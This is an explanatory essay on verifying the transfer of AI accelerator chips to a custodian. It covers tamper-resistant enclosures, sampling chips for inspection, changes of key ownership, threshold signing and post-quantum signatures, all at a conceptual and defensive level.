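Their makers also publish little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne explain that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so companies often rely on secrecy. In a handover, a rival's inspectors couldn't judge secret defences, but publishing the details would help attackers.

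### How a sealed enclosure works

FlexHEG depends on its sealed enclosure, because an attacker could otherwise cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit.

In one version that Petrie and Aarne describe, fine conductors run back and forth through the walls. A circuit keeps measuring their electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through. Another version sends radio waves around the inside and checks whether they still reflect in the same way. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, laser light or radiation. Many sensors that can each trigger the response are safer than one, because an attacker can't prevent the response by disabling a single sensor.

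How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what it is meant to protect. Deleting the keys stops an attacker from signing false reports or reading confidential data. It may not stop the attacker from using the accelerator, so a lock on future use needs to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest applying a destructive voltage, changing thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches that the chip needs, or burning part of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it with a remote message. A remote trigger would give someone another way to stop the custodian from using its chips.

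The sensors need a battery when the main power is off. If an enclosure did nothing when its battery died, the former holder could store the chip until then and alter it undetected. If the enclosure destroyed the chip instead, an honest owner could lose spare chips it had in storage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping chips powered even during shipping.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery. It turns the small accidents of manufacture into a key. In an enclosure, it works like this:

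1. The factory builds the conductors into the walls. No two enclosures come out exactly alike.

2. When the device starts, it measures the conductors and computes a key from the results. It doesn't store this key while the power is off.

3. The device uses the key to decrypt other secrets, such as the private key that signs its attestation reports.

4. If someone has cut through the wall, the measurements are different. The device computes the wrong key, and its secrets stay encrypted.

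The protection therefore survives years in storage. Many chips already have a simpler PUF based on their memory circuits, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that this kind doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

Computing the key from an enclosure PUF can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the device still needs active sensors while it runs. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something the key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware, but a single employee of the chipmaker could leak a readable copy that would work on all the former holder's chips. With that copy, the 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse could keep calculating even though they could no longer sign reports.

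### Fitting an enclosure around an AI server

Devices protected against tampering have mostly been small and produced little heat. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to escape through the enclosure that protects the chip from tampering.

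Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to cool an enclosed chip. A very thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, if it conducted heat well enough. Air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, while radio sensors checked the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

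Repairs are another problem, because nobody should be able to open a sealed enclosure. Suppose 5 per cent of accelerators need a repair each year. A sealed server with eight of them would have a 34 per cent chance of needing at least one repair that year, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the machine can keep working after a few failures. Larger enclosures are still quicker to develop, since they don't have to fit closely around each chip, but an attacker who gets into one can reach everything inside.

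False alarms cost more when an enclosure responds to tampering by destroying its contents. If one enclosure in a thousand did this by mistake each year, the custodian would lose about 100 of its 100,000 chips annually, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. The custodian could afford that loss, but a fault that set off many enclosures at once would be disastrous.

Little has been published about how any of this performs on AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues say engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on the kind of chips used for training. Petrie and Aarne mention a radio-sensing prototype, but its detection tests involved only metal probes. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had tested flexHEG or embedded off-switches against physical attack.

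Some people are building parts of the system. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, demonstrated a modified GPU heatsink that destroys the hardware, and argued that destruction is more reliable than erasing keys. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job notice, jonathan h says that its product prevents alterations as small as a nanometre to AI chips, but he gives no test results, so a buyer would want a hostile laboratory to try to break one.

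### What chipmakers leave out of their promises

The accelerators in the example have no such enclosure, so their keys depend on the protection inside the server's own chips. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that low-cost physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on current server processors and, through them, on Nvidia GPUs.

Intel replied that its products are still not meant to withstand attacks of this type. Its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), covers research on third-, fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, and offers no fix.

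That exclusion is reasonable in an ordinary cloud data centre, where the customer mainly fears hackers and nosy administrators, and the cloud company uses cameras and locked cages to keep its own staff away from the hardware. In a handover, the former holder controlled those cameras and cages. Gloria Z thinks physical attacks on keys would be fairly easy for a party to a treaty, and counts them among the threats a verifier must consider.

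If the company copied the attestation keys from some of its server processors a year before the handover, the processors would still arrive in working order with the right firmware and pass the custodian's checks. After the handover, the company could use the copied keys to sign false reports that appeared to come from those processors, and a rival state reading the reports remotely could not tell them from genuine ones. The custodian is harder to fool because it can challenge the processors directly.

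The custodian could replace the processors, which would be much cheaper than replacing the accelerators because a typical server has two processors and eight accelerators. New processors that the former holder had never touched would restore that half of the evidence on the day of the transfer. But a rival that distrusts the custodian would not be satisfied for long, because the custodian could attack the new processors in the same way.

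Nvidia's confidential computing has a similar exclusion. AMD's *Physical Security*, which covers some of its programmable chips, leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the equipment. A verifier therefore has to find out whether the server maker added any such protection.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI models, calls for accelerators that keep a model safe even when someone physically attacks the hardware. If AI companies start to demand such accelerators to protect their own models, future handovers will be easier to verify, though this won't help with chips already in service.

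### Looking for changes inside the chip

A perfect enclosure can't help if the chip inside was compromised before it left the factory. Checking for this starts with a public design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the root of trust. Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks, but that fabrication and the supply chain are still quite opaque.

To check the factory's work, the parties could compare finished chips with the design:

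1. They agree on a design and publish it.

2. They choose chips at random from a finished batch.

3. A laboratory removes the layers of each chip one at a time and photographs them, which destroys the chip.

4. Software works out the circuits from the photographs and compares them with the published design.

The last step is still a research problem, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open challenges for verification. Engineers write a chip's design as code that describes what the circuits should do. Software then converts this code into a layout made of billions of shapes, and two correct layouts of the same code can look very different. The parties could also publish the final layout, which would make the photographs easier to compare, but they would then have to show that the layout matches the code.

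Larger chips are harder both to alter and to inspect. O'Gara and colleagues observe that smaller features and more layers also make it difficult for an attacker to find the right place to alter and for a defender to find the alteration. A small guarantee processor is therefore much better suited to this kind of inspection than an H100.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to rely less on photographs. The guarantee processor could be a programmable chip, made of a grid of identical blocks that the owner configures later. An altered block is easier to spot in a regular pattern, and the owner can choose among many equivalent configurations, so a dishonest factory wouldn't know which block to alter. Alternatively, a device could contain three guarantee processors from different makers that run the same program and vote on the result. If one came from the United States, one from China and one from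 a third country, a false result would win the vote only if two of them produced it.

These methods are for hardware that the parties have yet to build. The design of the former holder's H100s is secret, so unless Nvidia shares it, a laboratory can only compare the chips with one another. That comparison might reveal a few chips that the former holder had altered, but it would not reveal a back door that Nvidia had built identically into all of them.

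### How many chips to inspect

Nobody can photograph every layer of 100,000 chips and still have chips to use, so inspectors have to take a sample. Let p be the share of chips that someone has altered, and d the chance that an inspection reveals the alteration in an altered chip. One randomly chosen chip then exposes the tampering with probability pd and fails to do so with probability 1 − pd. The chance that n chips all fail to expose it is (1 − pd)^n, so:

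> chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If the former holder altered 1 per cent of the chips and inspection detects every alteration, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered chip, as with the surprise memory tests. If inspection detects only half of the alterations, pd falls to 0.005, and inspectors need to check about 600 chips for the same chance.

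| Share of chips altered | Inspection never misses | Inspection finds half | Inspection finds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | about 30,000 |

(The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It slightly overstates the largest samples, because inspectors wouldn't pick the same chip twice.)

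If inspection destroys the chips, inspecting 300 would cost $9 million and inspecting 600 would cost $18 million, which is modest for a fleet worth $3 billion. Inspecting 30,000 would cost $900 million and destroy nearly a third of the compute.

A clean sample doesn't show that every chip is clean. If the former holder had altered 100 of 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would miss them all 74 per cent of the time, even with perfect inspection. The loss would be small if an altered chip only let someone steal the work on that chip, but if it let them attack the rest of the cluster, one could be enough to compromise it.

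The former holder must not know which chips the inspectors will choose. The custodian should therefore take delivery of the whole fleet and seal it before anyone draws the sample. If a rival state is also watching, both sides could contribute random numbers to the draw, so that neither could control the result.

The value of d is the hardest part to estimate. A separate team could alter some chips and secretly mix them into the sample to see how many the inspectors find. If they found 10 of 20 altered chips, the best estimate of d would be 0.5, though the true value could plausibly be between about 0.27 and 0.73. A state might also use an alteration that the test team hadn't thought of.

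That possibility also exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats each inspection as another chance to detect cheating. If the method can't detect a particular kind of alteration, d is zero for that kind, and inspecting more chips doesn't help. The same problem arises with a back door in the design. Every chip has it, so p is 100 per cent and inspecting one chip can reveal it, but only if the laboratory knows what to look for.

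Cheap inspections that leave the chip intact can be effective even if each one misses most alterations, provided the misses are independent. Suppose inspectors check all 100,000 boards with a method that catches a tenth of alterations. If the former holder altered 100 chips, the chance of missing every one is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. With 32 altered chips, it is about 3 per cent. A sensible plan would combine a quick look at every board with a destructive examination of a few hundred chips, since one method may catch an alteration that the other misses.

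### Ansari's case for tamper evidence

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance doesn't need to be impossible to alter. How much protection it needs depends on the attacker, and Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers.

Commercial companies want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and will mostly look for software flaws to exploit. Existing features such as secure boot can prevent much of this if engineers implement them properly.

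Well-funded criminal or other non-state groups may physically attack some chips. Ansari thinks this is a problem for embedded off-switches, because Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors per lock looks tight once designers add the defences that smart cards and payment terminals need.

States have laboratories that can open a chip and change or read its circuits. But they have to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious danger from states is a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it affects a whole production run.

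Ansari therefore proposes a standard similar to the IAEA's. Protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. Against states, it should ensure that an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later by examining the chip or spotting discrepancies in the registry.

Tamper evidence suits the chips in the custodian's hall. Inspectors can reach them, the custodian has a reason to cooperate, and a former holder that altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would run a high risk of discovery if the inspection method worked reasonably well. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what chips have done. They add that older kinds of seal may not be perfectly secure, but that defeating them unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would probably be difficult. Tamper evidence is also cheaper than tamper response,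 since the enclosure probably needs no battery and no way to destroy its contents.

Other researchers would rely on seals even less. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats guards, access controls and wiring inspections as essential to its scheme. It doesn't require inspectors to examine the silicon, and it doesn't rely on PUFs, seals or signing keys as the only defence. This is a sound approach to tampering after the transfer, but it doesn't establish whether the former holder altered the chips earlier. Strict control of the wiring would still limit what a hidden alteration could achieve.

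### Chips that no inspector will see

The case against Ansari's standard is strongest for chips outside the hall, because evidence of tampering is useless if nobody inspects it. The former holder could leave all 100,000 delivered chips untouched, break the locks on the 1,000 it kept, and pass every inspection. The sampling formula applies only to chips that inspectors can draw from, and the altered ones would not be among them.

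Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering isn't enough when on-chip controls have to enforce a commitment about a chip's future use. A broken seal doesn't deter a party that is willing to be caught, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states, but acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate what that would cost per chip.

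An attack that would be too slow or expensive to use on 100,000 chips can be practical for a small stock. A thousand accelerators cost about $30 million to buy, but a state that had promised to give them up might pay several times as much to unlock them secretly, particularly if it had no other source of chips. A team that learned to unlock ten a day would finish in 100 days.

A standard based on later discovery also has the problem that discovery may come too late. One thousand chips at full speed do 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so an annual inspection of the custodian's hall could find evidence of a violation that ended months before. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator should regularly send a signal that it is working normally, and that inspectors should investigate any that stop. This would bring inspectors to the hall much sooner, but it would not help with chips stored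 offline in a warehouse, which send no signals.

O'Gara and colleagues mention that owners replace accelerators after a few years. This favours the defender, because each new generation can correct the flaws of the last and attackers then have to start again. But the former holder could go on working on the locks of its hidden chips long after everyone else had moved to newer chips.

A chip with a broken lock counts as unlicensed, so 32 of them running at full speed could reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in a year, and about 320 could reach the European one. If licences were the only safeguard, the locks would have to hold on about 97 per cent of the 1,000 hidden chips to keep them below MIRI's threshold. Ansari is probably right that a state couldn't secretly unlock tens of thousands of chips one by one, which would reassure a rival that feared a large hidden fleet. But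 the difficulty of unlocking chips individually gives much less protection against a state that needs only a few hundred.

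## Who holds the keys after the transfer

A former holder with the private key that signs licences could license all 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse in an afternoon. With the maker's firmware key, it could write firmware that the custodian's 100,000 chips would accept as genuine, and an inspector would find every board untouched. The control claim therefore depends on who holds a fairly small number of keys and who runs the services that verifiers consult.

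### The keys and services on the list

| Key or service | Who has it today | What its holder could do after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority (the keys that certify each chip's identity) | The maker | Certify a fake chip, so that ordinary software could send valid reports |
| Firmware-signing key | The maker | Sign firmware with a back door or an off switch |
| Each chip's own identity key | The chip, unless someone kept or extracted a copy | Sign false reports in that chip's name |
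| Owner and boot keys (which decide what software a server starts) | The former holder, the server maker and operating-system vendors | Start their own software on the custodian's machines |
| Licence-signing key | Nobody, because no working licence system exists | License hidden chips, or refuse to renew the custodian's licences |
| Reference values (the hashes that count as good) | The maker | Approve bad firmware, or leave out good firmware so that honest chips fail |
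| Revocation service | The maker | Declare good certificates invalid, or fail to report a stolen key |

The servers' ordinary processors have a similar set of keys, mostly in the hands of Intel or AMD.

Gloria Z finds the origin of the hardware keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who can certify a key can in principle produce a valid report about any software without having a chip. Several groups may have that power. For its networking devices, Nvidia keeps the certificate authority just below the root at its headquarters and has separate ones for its manufacturing facilities. The H100's certificate chain also includes an authority that certifies individual chips, so one dishonest employee with access to it might be able to forge a report.

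Reference values and revocation affect only what a verifier concludes about a chip, so neither can stop the chip directly. They become more powerful if a chip must pass attestation to renew its licence. The maker could then shut down the custodian's chips by revoking their certificates, even if another organisation signed the licences.

The H100 and its driver use 44 keys to protect the traffic between them, according to Gu and colleagues' counts for each part of the chip. All 44 come from a secret that the chip and driver negotiate when confidential mode starts, so a restart replaces them automatically.

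### Ukraine's missiles after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Forces there guarded the missiles, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system needed to launch them. Under an agreement that December, the Russian president could decide to use the weapons only with the consent of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine therefore had physical possession of the warheads and a formal veto over their use, but no authority to launch them. It sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996, after receiving security assurances.

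A custodian whose chips need licences from someone else would be in much the same position. An H100 without a licence check is different, because it keeps working unless somebody uses a key against it. Possession also gives the holder time to try to get around the controls. Ukraine had engineers who had helped to build Soviet missiles, and historians still disagree about whether they could have taken over the launch controls. A custodian could try to work around a maker's keys too, but it would have to attack its own hardware.

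### Why the transfer must replace keys

If the former holder offered to delete its keys, inspectors would struggle to confirm that no copies remained. A common type of private key is only 32 bytes long, or 64 typed characters, so it would fit on a slip of paper, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors who watch an engineer crush a storage drive learn only that one copy is gone. Ruling out other copies is harder than ruling out a hidden warehouse, because a key needs no electricity or building.

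A hardware security module, a sealed device that creates keys and signs with them internally, gives somewhat better evidence. If the module created the key and never released it, destroying the module destroys the key. The verifier would still have to trust the module's maker and the module's records from the years when the former holder had it. Many modules also allow backups, so a copy of the key could survive.

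A sound transfer therefore changes the keys that the chips obey, so that copies of the old ones become useless. It also gives the verifier something to test:

1. Before the transfer, the verifier records the public key that the chips currently obey.

2. After the transfer, the former holder signs a harmless piece of firmware with the old private key.

3. The verifier checks that signature against the recorded public key. Otherwise the former holder could sign with the wrong key, and the chips would refuse the firmware for the wrong reason.

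4. Inspectors try to load the firmware on chips that they choose at random. Every chip should refuse it.

As with the earlier samples, testing 300 chips would probably be enough to expose a transfer that had missed 1 per cent of the fleet. The test can't reveal a secret second key that the chips accept.

The order of replacement matters too. If the management module, a small computer on a server's motherboard, still runs the company's software, it could send the custodian's new passwords to the company. The custodian should first cut the outside connections, then replace the management modules and the firmware, then the boot keys, and finally the user accounts.

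### A change of owner, step by step

Engineers have worked on transfers of this kind for years, mainly so that companies can resell servers. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) defines a device's firmware owner as the party that controls what firmware may run on it. This party need not have bought the device or have it in its possession.

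OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, has one of the most detailed published procedures. In the running example, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* would work like this:

1. The company erases its secrets from the chip and signs an unlock command. From then on, the chip's attestation shows that it is unlocked and names no owner.

2. The custodian creates three pairs of keys on its own equipment. One is for its startup software, one for unlocking the chip in future, and one for approving the next owner.

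3. The custodian gives the three public keys to the company, which signs them. The maker could sign them instead.

4. The chip restarts and checks that signature against the company's stored key, or against a maker's key from the factory.

5. The chip erases the company's software, generates a new random secret and stores the custodian's public keys. The owner's identity key for attestation comes from this secret, so the company can't know it.

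6. The chip restarts with the custodian's software. If the custodian's signature on it is valid, the chip disables the company's keys and locks itself to the custodian.

The company's keys stay on the chip until the last step, so a damaged file doesn't make the chip useless. But a chip that gets stuck after step 5 has not changed hands, so a verifier should accept only reports that show the locked state and the custodian's identity. The chip also generates a new random number at each transfer, and any later unlock command must include it, so the company can't reuse an old command.

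The custodian should read what the company signs in step 3. The signed file can contain restrictions, such as which device may use the keys, and according to OpenTitan, a later transfer can't remove those restrictions.

Caliptra, another open root of trust, is a small block that chip designers can build into a larger processor. According to the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips. Both the maker and the owner must sign Caliptra's firmware. Its attestation includes the owner's key, so a rival state could check that every chip reports the same custodian's key.

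The obvious way to store an owner's key is to burn it into fuses, but nobody can unburn a fuse, so this ties the chip to one owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes an alternative for Caliptra. The owner's keys go into ordinary flash memory, in a record that the chip seals with a secret key:

> sealing key = function of (the chip's own secret, number of fuses burned)

Each time an owner locks or unlocks the chip, the chip burns one fuse. Suppose the company locks a new chip, which brings the count of burned fuses to 1. The company later unlocks it for the handover, which makes 2, and the custodian locks it again, which makes 3. If the company then restores a saved copy of its old record, the chip computes the sealing key for 3, which doesn't fit a record sealed at 1, so the chip rejects the record. With 128 fuses, a chip could go through 64 cycles of locking and unlocking.

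The design therefore doesn't need the protected memory that many older chips lack. An attacker could still erase the current record, and the chip wouldn't start normally until somebody supplied a backup. A record from one chip doesn't work on another, so the custodian needs several backups of each of the 100,000 records.

### Transfers that the old owner can undo

Palmer and colleagues describe the handover of a device between two fictional states that distrust each other, the Republic of Utopia and the People's Republic of Utopia. The device stores the current owner, the previous owner, a designated successor, and a setting that determines whether the previous owner can take the device back. While the setting allows this, both states effectively control the device.

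A reversible stage could be useful because the custodian could test the 100,000 chips for a month, and the company could recover them if the agreement collapsed. But the company would have given up nothing during that month. The transfer would become final only when the custodian removed the company's right to reverse it, and a rival would want to see that change on every chip. Palmer and colleagues mark irreversible transfers as events to audit, which suits this purpose.

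They also describe an indirect transfer through a service key that both states know. The old owner gives control to the service key, and the new owner uses that key to claim the device. This lets the two sides act at different times, but in one version anyone with the service key, including the old owner, can claim the device before the new owner does. Naming the successor in advance prevents this.

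A design for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, deliberately leaves a similar gap. Hillier and Zhang, of Nvidia, propose that a chip without an owner should accept keys from whoever installs them first. This makes resale easier because the old and new owners never have to deal with each other. In a handover, however, the company's engineers would be well placed to install keys before the custodian does, perhaps through their old remote-management account. The custodian should therefore install its keys in its own hall, after the outside connections are cut, and check the result by attestation.

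Hillier and Zhang also propose resetting the oldest acceptable firmware version to the manufacturer's default whenever a chip changes owner. This is fair to the new owner, who may have different policies, but it could let the chip accept old firmware with known flaws. The custodian therefore has to set its own minimum version before using the chip.

### What the maker can still do

If a chip accepts only its owner's keys and the owner loses them, the chip becomes unusable. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the manufacturer an override, for use during repairs, that returns a locked chip to its ownerless state. Caliptra also has an override, and CHIPS Alliance calls the manufacturer's key for it the "highest privilege key in the system".

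A maker working with the former holder could use this key to clear the custodian's lock, and the former holder could then install its own keys. They would need access to the machines, and later reports would show the wrong owner, but the custodian might not notice until its work had stopped.

The designs allow chips without an override. Hillier and Zhang say that makers may let owners switch the override off, and Caliptra disables it permanently on any chip whose fuses for the recovery key are blank. Without an override, nobody can rescue a chip after a mistake. If the custodian lost the keys to 1,000 such chips, replacing the chips would cost $30 million.

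OpenTitan gives the maker less power. The maker can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock a chip that already has an owner. However, the maker signs the early firmware that enforces this rule, so an owner that accepts a new version is trusting the maker not to have changed the rule.

Dual signing limits the maker's power over updates. Hillier and Zhang's design requires the owner's signature as well as the maker's. Neither the maker nor the custodian can install firmware alone, so the maker can't add a back door without the custodian's approval. Either can block an update, but the chips keep working with their current firmware.

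### Keys that today's owners can't replace

The chips in the example have none of these ownership features. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, and Gu and colleagues describe the H100's identity key as unique and immutable. An owner alone therefore can't replace the key that approves the GPU's firmware, the GPU's identity key, or Nvidia's certificate for that identity. The H100 can revoke an old firmware key, but this doesn't let the owner add a new one. Baker and colleagues suggest passing firmware approval to a verifier, but that would require Nvidia's help.

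The owner has more freedom with the rest of the server and can change the boot certificates on the motherboard, replace a plug-in management module and buy new CPUs.

The new owner can also rely less on Nvidia. A draft from the Open Compute Project describes how a new owner can issue its own identity certificates for the devices it receives. It has to trust the maker's certificates only on the day it issues its own. If someone later stole the maker's root key and used it to certify fake devices, verifiers that accepted only the new owner's certificates would reject them.

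A custodian with H100s could get part of this benefit without new chip features. It would list each GPU's public identity key on delivery and accept reports only from GPUs on the list. Nvidia, or someone with Nvidia's keys, could then no longer add imaginary GPUs to the fleet. A rival state could keep its own copy of the list if its inspectors were present when the custodian made it.

The list doesn't help if the former holder has already copied a real GPU's key. For chips with Caliptra, the Open Compute Project's draft has the new owner burn fresh random bits into the chip's fuses. The chip combines these bits with its factory secret to compute a new identity key, which a former holder who extracted the factory secret years earlier would not know. The custodian would have to do this with each chip physically present, since someone with the old secret could otherwise answer in the chip's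 place. The draft is unfinished and leaves out revocation, but it is the most promising published answer to copied keys.

The custodian of today's chips can do little with the firmware except freeze it. The custodian can save a version that experts have examined, keep its own copy of the matching reference values and refuse updates. This stops the maker from adding a back door later but also leaves any newly discovered flaw unfixed.

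### Splitting a key among several parties

Threshold signing prevents any one party from using a key alone. The parties divide a private key into n shares, and any k shares together can produce a signature. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so a chip needs only one public key to check it. Under FlexHEG, the chip instead counts separate signatures from separate keys.

The simplest case, with k = 2, works like a line on a graph. The secret key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each party knows one other point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For k = 3, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to determine. Practical systems use very large whole numbers, and the parties combine their calculations without assembling the key in one place.

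Any k parties can misuse the key if they collude. To block a signature, enough parties have to refuse that fewer than k remain:

> parties needed to block = n − k + 1

The table compares two arrangements for five parties. For illustration, it assumes that each party has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable or refusing to sign.

| | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
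|---|---|---|
| Parties that can misuse the key together | 3 | 4 |
| Parties that can block a signature | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that enough parties are corrupt to misuse it | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Chance that too few are available to sign | 0.9% | 8% |

Requiring a fourth signature makes misuse almost 20 times less likely, but it makes a deadlock nearly 10 times more likely.

The calculation treats the parties as independent, but states have allies. Suppose the five parties are the United States and an ally, China and a partner, and one neutral country. With a 3-of-5 threshold, either pair can sign if it persuades the neutral country. With a 4-of-5 threshold, neither pair can sign without a member of the other pair, but either pair can block a signature.

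Whether to require 4 of 5 signatures or 3 of 5 depends on what happens when too few parties sign. If the signatures approve new firmware, a deadlock leaves the chips running as before, so 4 of 5 makes sense. If they renew a licence, a deadlock stops the custodian's chips, which favours 3 of 5. The drawback is that three colluding parties could license the chips in the warehouse.

Splitting a key doesn't stop parties from keeping copies. When a party leaves, the others can divide the same key into new shares, but the old shares still work with one another. If any three of five shares are enough to sign, three former members who kept theirs could still sign. A party that creates the key alone and then divides it could also keep the whole key. The parties should therefore create the key jointly, and if they no longer trust enough of the former members, they should give the chips a new public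 key.

### Which party should hold which key

The chipmaker is the most convenient holder of the keys. Nvidia, for example, knows its chips, can fix flaws quickly and already runs the services that check them. But the chips' former holder may have influence over the maker, and the dispute over the H20 showed that a maker's denial can do little to settle suspicions. If Google gave up its own TPUs but kept the keys as their maker, it would still control them.

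The custodian should hold the owner and boot keys, since it is supposed to be the only party directing the chips. Giving it the licence key as well would protect it from a shutdown. A rival state might object, because a custodian secretly loyal to the former holder could license the 1,000 chips in the warehouse.

Joint custody by rival states deals with that suspicion, because if both the United States and China had to sign, neither could license hidden chips alone. But requiring both signatures is the arrangement most prone to deadlock, since either side can block everything. With three-day licences, a quarrel unrelated to AI could stop 100,000 chips before the end of the week. Joint custody works better for firmware, although an urgent security fix might have to wait while the two governments argued.

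An international body could sign licences on a fixed schedule with its own staff. But police in the country hosting its offices could seize a key kept there, so the body would have to split its key among several countries. If it was also the custodian, a single organisation would hold both the compute and the permission to use it, which is the concentration of power that critics of these controls fear.

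Dividing the keys looks safer than giving them all to one party. The custodian could hold the owner and boot keys, the maker's signature could be necessary but not sufficient for new firmware, and a separate body could issue licences that need three of five signatures. Makers of future chips could leave the recovery fuses blank. With H100s, the custodian can take over the server's boot keys, but it can't make the GPU's firmware checks require its own signature. It would have to limit the maker's remaining power by freezing the firmware and monitoring the connection.

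### Whether fused keys can outlast quantum computers

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Ordinary computers can't work out the private key from the public one in any practical time, but a large enough quantum computer could. An attacker with such a computer wouldn't have to steal the private key, because the public key is available to everyone.

This would undo much of the protection described so far, because the former holder could work out signing keys it had never held.

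A 2022 US national security memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance giving the same year for completing the move to methods designed to resist them. One such method is ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices. NIST published it as a standard in August 2024.

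A chip can move to these signatures only if its startup code can check them. Their larger public keys need not take up much fuse space. The version of ML-DSA in Caliptra has public keys of 2,592 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve keys, but the fuses store only a 48-byte hash that covers both. The startup code is a bigger obstacle because it can't be changed after the chip is made. If it can check only the older signatures, new firmware can add a stronger check for the software that loads later, but an attacker who can forge the old signature can replace that firmware and remove the check.

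OpenTitan's published transfer procedure uses RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so it would need a new version. Caliptra is better prepared. Its startup code checks the maker's public keys against the hash in the fuses, and CHIPS Alliance specifies that those keys include an elliptic-curve key and either an ML-DSA key or a key for LMS, an older method based only on hashes. The recovery override needs valid signatures from both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key, so an attacker would have to break both methods. LMS would be a useful reserve if researchers found a weakness in lattices, which ML-DSA relies on, but each LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, which is acceptable for firmware but awkward for billions of licences.

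Whether the H100s in the example can check the new signatures depends on startup code that Nvidia keeps closed. If they can't, neither the custodian nor Nvidia can fix this with an update. The chips would keep calculating, but their reports could no longer be trusted once someone could compute the keys.

A fused identity also has no practical expiry date. In Caliptra's specification, the maker's certificate for a chip expires on the last day of the year 9999, and nobody can renew it. The parties to a handover should therefore agree on an earlier date after which they will stop accepting the older kind of signature. For a licence check, they could also use Petrie's locks that share secret bits with the licensor, because those locks contain no public key for a quantum computer to attack.
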